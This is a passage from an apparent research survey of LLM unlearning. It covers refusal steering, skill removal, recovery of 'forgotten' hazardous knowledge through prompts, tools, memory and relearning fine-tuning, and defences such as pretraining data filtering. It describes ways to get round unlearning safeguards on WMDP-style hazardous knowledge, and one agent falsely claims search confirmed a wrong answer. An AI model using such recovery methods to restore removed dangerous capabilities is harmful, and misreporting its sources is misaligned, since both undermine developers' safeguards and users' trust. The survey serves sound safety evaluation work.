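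REDaCT works while the model is running and doesn't change its weights, so by the definitions used here it isn't unlearning. A small classifier reads the trace one sentence at a time. At the first leak, the software cuts off the rest of the trace, inserts up to 16 learned vectors and lets the model continue. The researchers train these vectors with the loss

$$u_1 + \max(0,\, m_1 - u_2) + \max(0,\, u_3 - m_2)$$

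Here $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ measure how unlikely the model is to produce a refusal, the leaking continuation and ordinary reasoning about other authors, respectively, while $m_1$ and $m_2$ are constants. The first term makes a refusal more likely. The second makes the leak less likely, but has no further effect once $u_2$ reaches $m_1$. The third keeps the ordinary reasoning fairly likely, which helps to prevent gibberish.

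On the 8-billion-parameter model, no answers leaked, every response was a coherent refusal, and the trace-forgetting score was at least 0.977. Usefulness on other questions fell by at most 0.016 from 0.787. Responses to forgotten questions took about 6% longer in total. The classifier was trained on other questions about the same authors. That is reasonable for a known list of secrets, but the results don't show that the classifier would recognise a whole field of dangerous knowledge.

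*GUARD* and *REDaCT* both include R²MU in their experiments, but neither compares its own method with the other's or with CiPO. Their scores also come from different judges and starting models, so they can't be used to rank the three methods.

### Unlearning a skill

Some developers may want to remove an ability instead of a set of facts. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied mathematical skill learned through a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's final answers and training reinforces the successful attempts.

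They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, and tried to remove its ability in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. Their method, MAST, applies gradient ascent to only 96 of the 112 weight matrices in the attention layers. It ranks each matrix $t$ by

$$s_t = \rho_t \,\log\!\big(1 + \lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2\big)\,\big(1 + |c_t|\big)$$

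Here $\Delta_t$ is the change that reinforcement learning made to the matrix, $\rho_t$ is the share of that change outside the original matrix's main directions, and $c_t$ measures how closely the change aligns with the forgetting gradient. Since $\rho_t$ averaged almost 1 and the overall alignment was close to zero, the ranking probably depends mostly on the size of the change.

| Model | Target problems (of 150) | Other MATH problems (of 200) | GSM8K (of 256) |
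|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 34 | 58 | 124 |
| After worked solutions | 43 | 79 | 191 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| After gradient ascent on all weights | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| After MAST | 37 | 76 | 190 |

After MAST, the model answered eight fewer target problems correctly, with almost no side effects, whereas gradient ascent on all the weights did widespread damage. But reinforcement learning had added only two correct answers on those problems, so the experiment doesn't show that MAST removed what the model had learned from reinforcement learning in particular.

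Zhou and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct text. After MAST, the average log-probability per token fell by 0.012 over the worked solutions but rose by 0.078 over the final answers. After gradient ascent on all the weights, it fell by 0.143 over the solutions and rose by 0.975 over the answers. The latter increase multiplies the typical probability of an answer token by about 2.7. The model answered fewer problems correctly even though the text of the correct answers had become more likely.

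This can happen because the model has to write its own solution before it reaches an answer. A drop of 0.012 per token is small, but over 200 tokens it makes a particular solution about eleven times less likely. A model that makes a mistake halfway will probably give a wrong answer, even if it could have finished the problem correctly from the right intermediate step. Lower accuracy on the forget set may therefore mean only that unlearning has disrupted the steps leading to the answer.

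The higher answer probability doesn't prove hidden skill either. If the researchers measured it with the correct solution already in the input, the model may just have become better at copying the result from the solution's last line.

### Hidden or lost?

A model can stop mentioning a fact in its reasoning trace and still have it in its weights. In the second stage of GUARD's training, for example, the guided model has exactly the original weights, so it still has all the facts it is meant to forget and refuses only because of the added vectors. The final model learns to imitate that behaviour, which it could do perfectly without losing the facts.

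One of Yan and colleagues' checks also supports this. When they left the trace out of the second-stage loss, the forgetting score was 0.79 for answers but only 0.14 for traces. When they left out the answer instead, the scores were 0.36 for answers and 0.60 for traces. If training had removed the underlying fact, suppressing it in one place should also have suppressed it in the other.

Reliably hiding a fact may be enough for a company that serves a model only through its own website, but it offers less protection once other people have the weights. A reasoning trace that omits the fact can also make auditing harder, because a leak in the trace is one of the few visible signs that the knowledge remains in the model.

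Yoon and colleagues found that forgotten answers could return when they cut the reasoning short, so varying the decoding settings is an obvious check. Wang and colleagues tried an empty reasoning trace with RMU but not with R²MU. Yan and colleagues kept the decoding settings fixed and varied the prompts. Paraphrases, role play and three-turn questioning lowered GUARD's answer-forgetting score only from 0.84 to between 0.78 and 0.80. Li and colleagues warn that leaks may persist under adversarial prompting.

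None of these tests checks whether a model can deduce a forgotten fact from facts it was meant to keep. *REDaCT* does include indirect questions, each combining about three forgotten answers on a shared topic, and no answers leaked. But R-TOFU's forget set covers everything about an author, so the model keeps little information from which to deduce the forgotten facts.

The published tests of Reasoned IDK, R²MU, CiPO and GUARD don't appear to include a relearning attack, which tries to restore removed knowledge through further training. Wang and colleagues say they did not examine further training. An attacker who had the model's weights could get around REDaCT without retraining by running the model without the classifier.

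## Can tools, memory and retrieved text restore removed knowledge?

People often give AI models documents, a memory of earlier conversations or a search engine. The information limit on inference doesn't rule out recovering a removed fact from these sources.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) concluded in *UnUnlearning* that even exact unlearning can't stop a model from using forbidden knowledge, because the prompt can put that knowledge back. They call this "ununlearning." Their argument applies when developers want a model to be unable to do something, such as help make a weapon. It explicitly excludes the deletion of personal data.

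### Rebuilding a tiger

Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Developers then remove the concept of a tiger perfectly. They can't also remove "big" and "striped", because the model needs both to reason about zebras. Anyone who defines a new word as "a big striped cat" can get the model to reason about tigers again.

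Shumailov and colleagues give a more worrying example in which developers remove every use of the word "bomb". An attacker describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and a model that still knows enough chemistry works out a recipe. A model that had never seen the word could do the same, so removing it more thoroughly wouldn't help. They conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect filters to have limits too.

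The argument has three premises:

- The model keeps the parts of the forbidden concept, because permitted tasks need them.
- The attacker can supply whatever is missing.
- The model can combine the two.

The earlier examples of family relationships and high-school chemistry support the first premise. Whether the second holds depends on what knowledge is missing. An attacker can easily supply a definition, but one who could paste in the whole recipe wouldn't need the model. The argument therefore matters most when the model can work out a lot from the little that the attacker supplies. For the third premise, Shumailov and colleagues rely on the general ability of language models to learn from their prompts, and they report no experiments of their own.

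### How much skill does it take to use supplied text?

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested the third premise in its easiest form in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*. They trained two models to unlearn 5% of TOFU, then asked them about the forgotten authors with the correct answer in the prompt. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 1. One of the unlearning methods, UNDIAL, trains a model towards altered token probabilities on the forget set instead of simply penalising the old answers.

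| Method | Gemma 2B, question only | Gemma 2B, answer supplied | Qwen3 8B, question only | Qwen3 8B, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The task takes little more than copying, and even a 2-billion-parameter model could usually do it after NPO. It still made some odd mistakes, such as answering Tokyo when the prompt stated that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi.

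The RMU models produced strings of meaningless syllables, evidently because RMU garbles activations even when the forgotten subject comes from the prompt. This blocks ununlearning, in which the prompt restores removed knowledge. But a reference model retrained without that knowledge could have read the answer from the prompt, so by the classic standard of matching such a model, the garbling puts the RMU models further from successful unlearning.

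Peng and colleagues regard the failure as a defect, because someone who supplies their own records or a chapter of a book should be able to ask about them. Their repair adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,c)\,\big\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid q,c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the forget set, $c$ is a text containing the answer, and KL measures how far the unlearned model's predictions are from the original model's. With this term, all three methods scored at least 0.95 when the prompt supplied the answer, and their scores on the question alone rose by at most 0.06. Adding the term would also make ununlearning easier, so a developer worried about weapons might not want it.

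Peng and colleagues also gave an RMU model one question containing three clues to an author's full name. The repaired model assembled the name and the unrepaired one did not. Working out a recipe from a description would take far more skill, so the harder form of the third premise remains largely untested here. The next section covers open-book tests on models that never saw the hazardous material.

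### Conversations that don't contain the answer

Text in the prompt can also affect an unlearned model without supplying the missing fact. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked two unlearned models WMDP biology questions after a five-question conversation in which the software corrected each wrong answer.

Llama-3-8B scored 25.3% after NPO, about the same as random guessing. Adding five related biology questions to the conversation raised its score to 31.3%, but adding five sociology questions raised it to 31.8%, so the added questions didn't need to be about biology.

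General damage to the model is a likely explanation. NPO had also cut its score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 57.4% to 27.7%, and the same conversations raised that score to between 31.8% and 35.8%. The model seems to have lost most of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions in general, and a few examples restored a little of it. The extra six points on WMDP are therefore weak evidence that biology knowledge in particular had returned.

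A second attempt at the same question had a much larger effect. Pan and Wang asked the Llama model to reconsider its answer carefully, without telling it whether the answer was right. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 47.8%, although it could reply only with a single letter and so couldn't reason in writing. The original model's accuracy barely changed. The request contained no information about biology, so most of this gain probably came from residual knowledge. Several unlearned models had nearly identical first scores, so they may have been choosing the same letter every time until the second request broke the pattern. But another model, Zephyr-7B, rose only from 24.7% to 25.1% after NPO.

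Telling the Llama model that its first answer was wrong raised its accuracy to 69.7%, but random guessing with the same feedback would reach 50%. A guesser would get a quarter of the questions right on the first try and a third of the rest on the second. When the software also blocked the first answer, the unlearned model corrected 60% of its mistakes, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some of the difference could come from choosing the longest remaining option, which is often correct on these questions.

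Again, RMU seemed more resistant. The RMU version of Llama changed its answer only 17.6% of the time when told it was wrong, and asking it to reconsider did not change its accuracy. But including five biology questions in the conversation cut its MMLU score from 55.2% to 23.0%. The model could no longer answer ordinary exam questions once the removed subject came up, much like Peng and colleagues' models.

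### Adding a search tool

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an unlearned model can look up the missing facts itself, which the researchers call tool-mediated recovery. They applied NPO and other unlearning methods to Qwen models, then placed the models in an agent that could search the web, read Wikipedia and query local databases of famous people and Harry Potter passages.

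The scores in the table measure how much of each reference answer appears, in order, in the model's reply. They are not percentages of correct answers. Lower scores mean more forgetting, and the last two columns show how far NPO lowered the score.

| Test and model size | Original | NPO | Original with tools | NPO with tools | Effect of NPO without tools | Effect of NPO with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
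| RWKU, 4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| RWKU, 7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 14.2 | 5.9 |
| RWKU, 8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 29.9 | 0.7 |
| MUSE, 4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 28.2 | 13.5 |
| MUSE, 7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

On RWKU, the unlearned 4-billion-parameter model with tools scored higher (68.6) than the original model without them (57.7). Tools also helped the original model, so this comparison doesn't show that they reversed the unlearning. They reduced the effect of NPO from 13.1 points to 6.0, and removed nearly all of it only in the 8-billion-parameter model.

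The type of question also mattered. On RWKU's plain questions, the 4B model with tools scored 78.3 after NPO, almost the same as the original model's 79.8. On fill-in-the-blank questions, it scored 48.2, compared with the original's 62.5. The remaining gap may exist because the original model can answer from its weights when a search fails, or because NPO makes the model worse at using what it finds.

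Chen and colleagues checked whether the agent's instructions alone could explain the rise. With the same instructions but no working tools, the unlearned 4B model scored 45.8, only 1.2 points above its score outside the agent. Turning the tools on added 22.8 points, so most of the rise came from the tools.

That doesn't prove that every recovered answer was in the search results. In one example, the unlearned agent was asked where Stephen King was born. It reported that its search had returned no specific result about his birthplace, then answered Portland, Maine "based on general knowledge". If that report was accurate, the agent recalled the answer from its weights. Checking whether each answer appeared in the retrieved text would separate such cases from answers recovered through search.

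### Training a model not to look

Chen and colleagues' remedy, agentic tool unlearning, adds a second stage of training after ordinary unlearning. The model answers questions in a simulated agent, and another language model judges the whole sequence of searches, results and replies. For questions about the forgotten subject, the judge uses this scale:

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model refused or gave nothing away | +1.0 |
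| The reply was ambiguous but did not clearly leak the answer | +0.3 |
| The model searched for the answer but did not expose it | −0.5 |
| Related information appeared along the way | −1.0 |
| The final reply gave the answer | −2.0 |

On other questions, the model receives rewards for correct answers and sensible tool use, and a penalty of 1.0 for an unnecessary refusal. Without these rewards and this penalty, it could score highly by refusing everything.

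For each question, the software samples four attempts and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Rewards of +1, −0.5, −1 and −2 have a mean of −0.625 and give $A_i$ values of about 1.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −1.3. The attempt that searched without exposing the answer earned −0.5, but its $A_i$ is slightly positive because two of the others were worse. If all four attempts leak the answer, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing, so the researchers often add safe replies such as "I do not know" to the group. A further penalty keeps the model close to its state after the first stage.

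On RWKU, this lowered the 4B agent's score from 68.6 to 47.5, not far above the 44.6 it scored without tools. On MUSE, the score fell from 29.8 to 15.8. The agent still used tools on 63.6% of questions about forgotten people, down from 76.6%, so the improvement can't come only from fewer searches.

The second stage took 1.97 hours, and the score for neighbouring facts that the model should keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8. Training the model on fixed refusals took 1.10 hours but lowered the forget score only to 59.9. The result also depended on the judge. Chen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge for their main results, and replacing it with a different 8-billion-parameter model left the forget score at 60.0.

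The scoring counts some false answers as successful forgetting. For example, before the second stage, the agent looked up who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories* and correctly named H. P. Lovecraft. After that stage, it searched a film database, named Ramsey Campbell and claimed that "external knowledge" confirmed this.

Users can also push the model back towards searching. Instructing it to retrieve information before answering raised the score from 47.5 to 59.6. The second stage changes the model's weights, so its effect remains when other people download the model. However, the model has learned to avoid or withhold an answer that is still easy to find.

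### What does AUBench test?

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Agent Unlearning Benchmark, or AUBench, which aims to examine weights, memory and tools under controlled conditions. The benchmark builds on TOFU's 200 fictional authors. It includes a small invented web of 800 pages and 4,000 fact records, which can be searched offline so that results don't change between experiments. For memory it uses Mem0, software that stores extracted facts and retrieves those that seem relevant to a question.

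They unlearned ten of the authors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B using gradient difference (GD), KL minimisation and NPO. GD combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. KL minimisation replaces the ordinary training with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set.

Each cell below gives the score for forgotten authors, then the score for authors the model should keep. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8 and 50.2, and Qwen scored 43.6 and 43.4.

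| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, GD | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
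| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Memory raised the forget score in five of the six cases, and Lin and colleagues interpret this as restored access to forgotten facts. That interpretation depends on what the memory contained, and their descriptions conflict. They write that they built the offline web from all 200 authors, which would include the ten forgotten ones. But in the caption of their overview diagram, they write that the memory and the web pages contain no record of the forgotten subject.

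The scores fit the caption better. Memory raised the average score for retained authors by about 18 points on Llama and 26 on Qwen, but it raised the score for forgotten authors by only about 1 point on Llama and 7 on Qwen. If the memory had covered both groups equally, we would expect more similar gains. Lin and colleagues' sample answers offer mixed evidence. Asked about the forgotten author Raven Marais, the model with memory correctly said that Marais's mother was a zoologist, which it could have drawn from the memory or from its weights. With search, the model described the childhood of another author, Simon Makoni, as might happen if there were no page about Marais to retrieve.

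If the records were missing, the rise in forget scores didn't come from the model recovering the removed facts from an outside source. Notes about other authors may have helped the model answer in the expected style, or helped it use residual knowledge, much as the sociology questions helped Pan and Wang's model.

The search results are even weaker evidence about forgetting, because search lowered the scores for both groups in all six cases. Qwen returned an empty answer to between 24% and 58% of questions. Llama almost never did, but its answers were poor. Search lowered scores even for authors whose pages should have been available, so this condition mostly tests whether the unlearned models can use the tool at all. Lin and colleagues accept that the low scores limit what they can conclude about recovery through tools. They didn't run the original models with memory or search, so the results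 can't show whether unlearning caused the difficulty. AUBench's search results therefore don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents could use their tools.

### Deleting something from an agent's memory

Deleting a fact from a model's weights isn't enough when an agent also stores it in memory, and deleting it only from memory may not be enough either. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a loop called backflow, in which the model can still produce a fact deleted from memory because it remains in the weights, and the agent can then save that output as a new memory. The paper proposes removing the fact from the weights and memory together.

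Even deleting the stored record is difficult. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 50 long, synthetic conversations in which users disclose personal facts and later ask the agent to forget some of them, with 135 such requests in total. Each conversation has a control version without the requests, so a system can't get credit for forgetting something it never stored.

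One study tested six memory systems with up to three language models. A request to forget a fact passed only if the system had stored the fact, stopped revealing it, resisted five kinds of attack and still remembered unrelated facts. The best result was two of 135 requests (1.5%), and most systems passed none.

This standard is strict because a request usually involves ten or more questions. A system with an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten questions right would pass only about 35% of requests. But the separate scores show that the problem is real. In the simplest test, which only asks for the deleted information, the six systems' success rates ranged from 7% to 41%.

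Xie and colleagues trace many failures to requests that never changed the stored memories. One system, which only saves and retrieves past messages, saved the request to forget along with the rest. Other systems deleted too much; with one language model, LangMem preserved only 20% of unrelated facts. When a user replaced an old fact with a new one, systems usually gave the new one, but attacks often recovered the old one.

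The language models' weights stayed fixed in these tests and never contained the invented facts. The facts were still in an external database that the operator controls, and the system retrieved them from there, so longer reasoning isn't needed to explain the recovery.

### Is looking something up a failure of unlearning?

By the classic standard, answering from retrieved text usually isn't a failure of unlearning. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies that standard to predictions, so an unlearned model should respond to any input as a reference model retrained without the removed data would. If the input includes a search result naming Stephen King's birthplace, the retrained model can use it, and the unlearned model should be able to as well. This supports Peng and colleagues' view that a model should be able to use supplied facts. It also means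 that a high score with tools isn't evidence of residual knowledge. Testing for residual knowledge would require giving the unlearned model and a retrained reference the same tools, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report doing.

The counterargument is that people use the whole system. Someone who asks an agent about a book doesn't see whether the answer came from the weights or from a search. Chen and colleagues are concerned with cases where the provider must prevent disclosure of certain content and can't rely on other developers' tools to do so. Naming the source wouldn't help in those cases, because the answer would still reveal the content. They don't claim that every attributed search result is a failure.

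Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different promises. A later search of a public website doesn't break a company's promise to remove the influence of someone's data from a model, but it does break a promise that the company's service won't reveal the information. An operator who tells a user that the agent has forgotten their address has failed if the address is still in the agent's memory, whatever the model's weights contain.

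An operator who controls the whole system can suppress knowledge without changing the model's weights. *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2024) adds entries to the database that a model consults. A question about a forbidden subject retrieves one of these entries, which leads the model to withhold the answer. This worked 93.6% of the time in an agent, but it gives no protection if someone runs the model without that database.

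The serious case for dangerous capabilities is the one Shumailov and colleagues warned about, where a search supplies only a missing definition and the model works out the rest. Chen and colleagues mostly used questions that a search can answer directly, so we can't tell from their results how often that happens.

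## Is data left out of training harder to recover than data unlearned?

Anyone who can download a model's weights can also train it further. Relearning attacks of this kind usually work against unlearned language models, but their success does not necessarily show that the knowledge survived unlearning. If an attacker trains a model on a chemistry textbook and it then answers chemistry questions, it may have learned the chemistry from the book. Likewise, the retrained image generators might have learned the erased concept from scratch, using the new pictures.

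### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes recovering a fact from learning it again. They make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of various twentieth-century events, and split the facts at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They then train the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Because the facts are unrelated, training on $T$ doesn't teach the model the answers in $V$. If accuracy on $V$ goes back up, the answers must still have been in the weights, and training on $T$ undid whatever was stopping the model from giving them.

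The information limit on inference extends to this case, because the training procedure computes the new weights $W'$ from the old weights $W$ and the facts in $T$:

$$I(V; W') \le I(V; T) + I(V; W \mid T)$$

When $T$ and $V$ are independent, the first term on the right is zero, so anything the attacker recovers about $V$ has to come from the unlearned weights, whose contribution is the second term.

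Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. They required each method to cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. The attack used 628 questions for training and 157 for testing. Their score is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model, after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model, after training on } T}$$

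For knowledge from the model's main training (the dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions), the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, or 80% of the original's margin over guessing.

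The control used invented people with randomly assigned birth years. A model that had never learned these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on $V$ after training on $T$, so practice with the question format helped very little. The WMDP results are less certain, since training on $T$ could teach a model to exploit clues in the wording or pick the longest option. Neither strategy helps a model choose between years, so the dates are the cleanest evidence of the three.

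When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays in an extra round of training and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so the attack recovered little from those two. Models also learn about TOFU's fictional authors in a short extra round of training, so unlearning may look more durable on TOFU than it would on knowledge from the main training. For this reason, Deeb and Roger recommend testing on knowledge from the main training, though they tried only one dataset taught in an extra round.

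A failed attack doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering the facts in $T$ might not help recover those in $V$. To test the attack against selective hiding, Deeb and Roger taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although they were still in the weights. Training on $T$ raised it to 83%. The attack worked against this kind of hiding, but it might fail if the facts were hidden in a more scattered way.

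### Reminders that don't contain the answer

An attacker may not have any of the removed facts to train on. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained unlearned models on related material that left out the answers. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to unlearn ten TOFU authors from a small model, Phi-1.5. They chose one book by each author, trained the model on questions about the author that didn't mention the book, and checked whether it could produce the missing title. In another, they trained an unlearned Llama-2-7b on Harry Potter text without the words "Hermione" or "Granger" and tested whether it could name her.

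Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. More relearning didn't always help, and on TOFU the success rate dropped after about 40 steps. Nobody can deduce the title of an invented book from the titles of its author's other books, so these recoveries suggest that some knowledge remained in the model after unlearning.

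They also tried training on public information. For 15 WMDP questions, they found articles on related subjects and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, checking that none directly answered a test question. They trained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on these paragraphs, then asked 70 questions without answer options and had GPT-4 rate the replies. Three unlearning methods had reduced the average rating from 5.92 to between 1 and 1.67. Training on the background text raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20.

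This rules out copying the answers from the new text, but leaves other explanations. The background was related to the questions, so a model might have worked some answers out. Relevant replies also get higher ratings. The sample reply from an unlearned model is badly garbled, so a model that only regained the ability to write sensibly about biology would score higher. Using the same paragraphs to train a model that had never seen the hazardous material would show how much of the rise came from these effects. Hu and colleagues suggest that similar text might also work if it were put in the prompt, without any training, but they didn't test this.

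### Why unlearning is easy to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause in the model's activations. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A few directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components each accounted for a little of the rest.

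Gradient ascent mostly changed the activations along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along minor components. The explanation is that most texts on a subject share the dominant components, so nearly every example in a relearning attack pushes the activations back the same way. Along a minor component, the pushes from different examples tend to cancel out. In Xiao and colleagues' simplified model, the share of the change that $n$ relearning steps reverse along component $k$ is about

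$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, n}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change along one component, it reverses only about 2.3% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They also combined it with an older method, CIR, which removes dominant components from the training updates instead. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions under Deeb and Roger's test. The original model scored 57.6%. MLP Breaking turns the outputs of MLP blocks away from their original directions.

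| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU made little difference alone, and CIR did more. Together they still left RMU's relearned score about 18 points above guessing. With MLP Breaking, they kept the score within seven points of guessing, and the model lost only 0.4 points on MMLU. But the formula describes changes that take longer to reverse, and the attack had a fixed length, so the low score could mean that most of the knowledge was still there but slow to return. Xiao and colleagues argue, however, that an attacker couldn't reliably reverse the minor changes even with unlimited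 steps, because the training signals average out.

A method from November 2026 has a similar weakness. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) restricts unlearning to the parts of a network that matter most for hazardous questions, and to directions that other tasks use little. This lowered Qwen3-8B's average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% while preserving 95.8% of its score on general tests. Even before any attack, the unlearned model still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. The method also slowed relearning, but strong enough training partly restored the capability.

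### Leaving the documents out

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, developers might do better to leave it out of training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*. They first had Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. A small classifier then checked whether training documents with at least two of these terms actually contained concerning content. More than 91% of documents had fewer than two of the terms and needed no further review, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training set.

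Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering did not visibly harm the models' general abilities. The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when each possible answer was scored separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it for the full 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models protected by methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the activations on hazardous text, as RMU does.

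This attack measures something different from Deeb and Roger's. Its training text covers the removed subject, so a filtered model that improves is probably learning the material for the first time. A second experiment gives better evidence of what the weights contained. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, the circuit-broken models quickly lost their protection, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Those articles could hardly have taught the missing biology, so the circuit-broken models must have retained it.

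O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much training. The attack used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training, and someone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps could usually run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents are only a harmless proxy, yet they cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking interfered with their use of the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the models were trained further and then given the questions with the abstracts. However, these questions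 test reading, not whether a filtered model could take a small hint and work out the rest, which is the harder kind of ununlearning.

### Filtering tokens and confining knowledge

A document filter keeps or drops a whole page, even if only one sentence is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They point out that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. They targeted medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, masking, the model could read these tokens but was never trained to predict them. In the other, removal, a placeholder replaced them.

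For each filtered model, they worked out how much ordinary training would make a model equally good at predicting medical text. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removal was equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents. The effect grew with model size.

They also trained the models on medical text until each matched an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU. Masking raised this to 3 times and removal to 13 times. So filtering may be only slightly harder or much harder to undo than unlearning, depending on how thoroughly it is done. Even a perfect classifier would leave in some text that contains no medical knowledge but can still improve a model's medical ability through inference during training.

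Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, assumed that some unwanted text would always get past the classifier. Their method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In their larger experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Training then follows three rules:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
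- Text labelled as safe runs with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the network learns to do without it.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. This is a form of ablation, but the earlier ablation experiments used networks whose abilities were spread over many components, with no attempt to separate them. Here, training puts the knowledge in weights the developers can locate. Unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also tends to update the reserved weights, because they already handle that subject. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled. After ablation, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

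Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and measured how long it took to recover:

| How they removed biology | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
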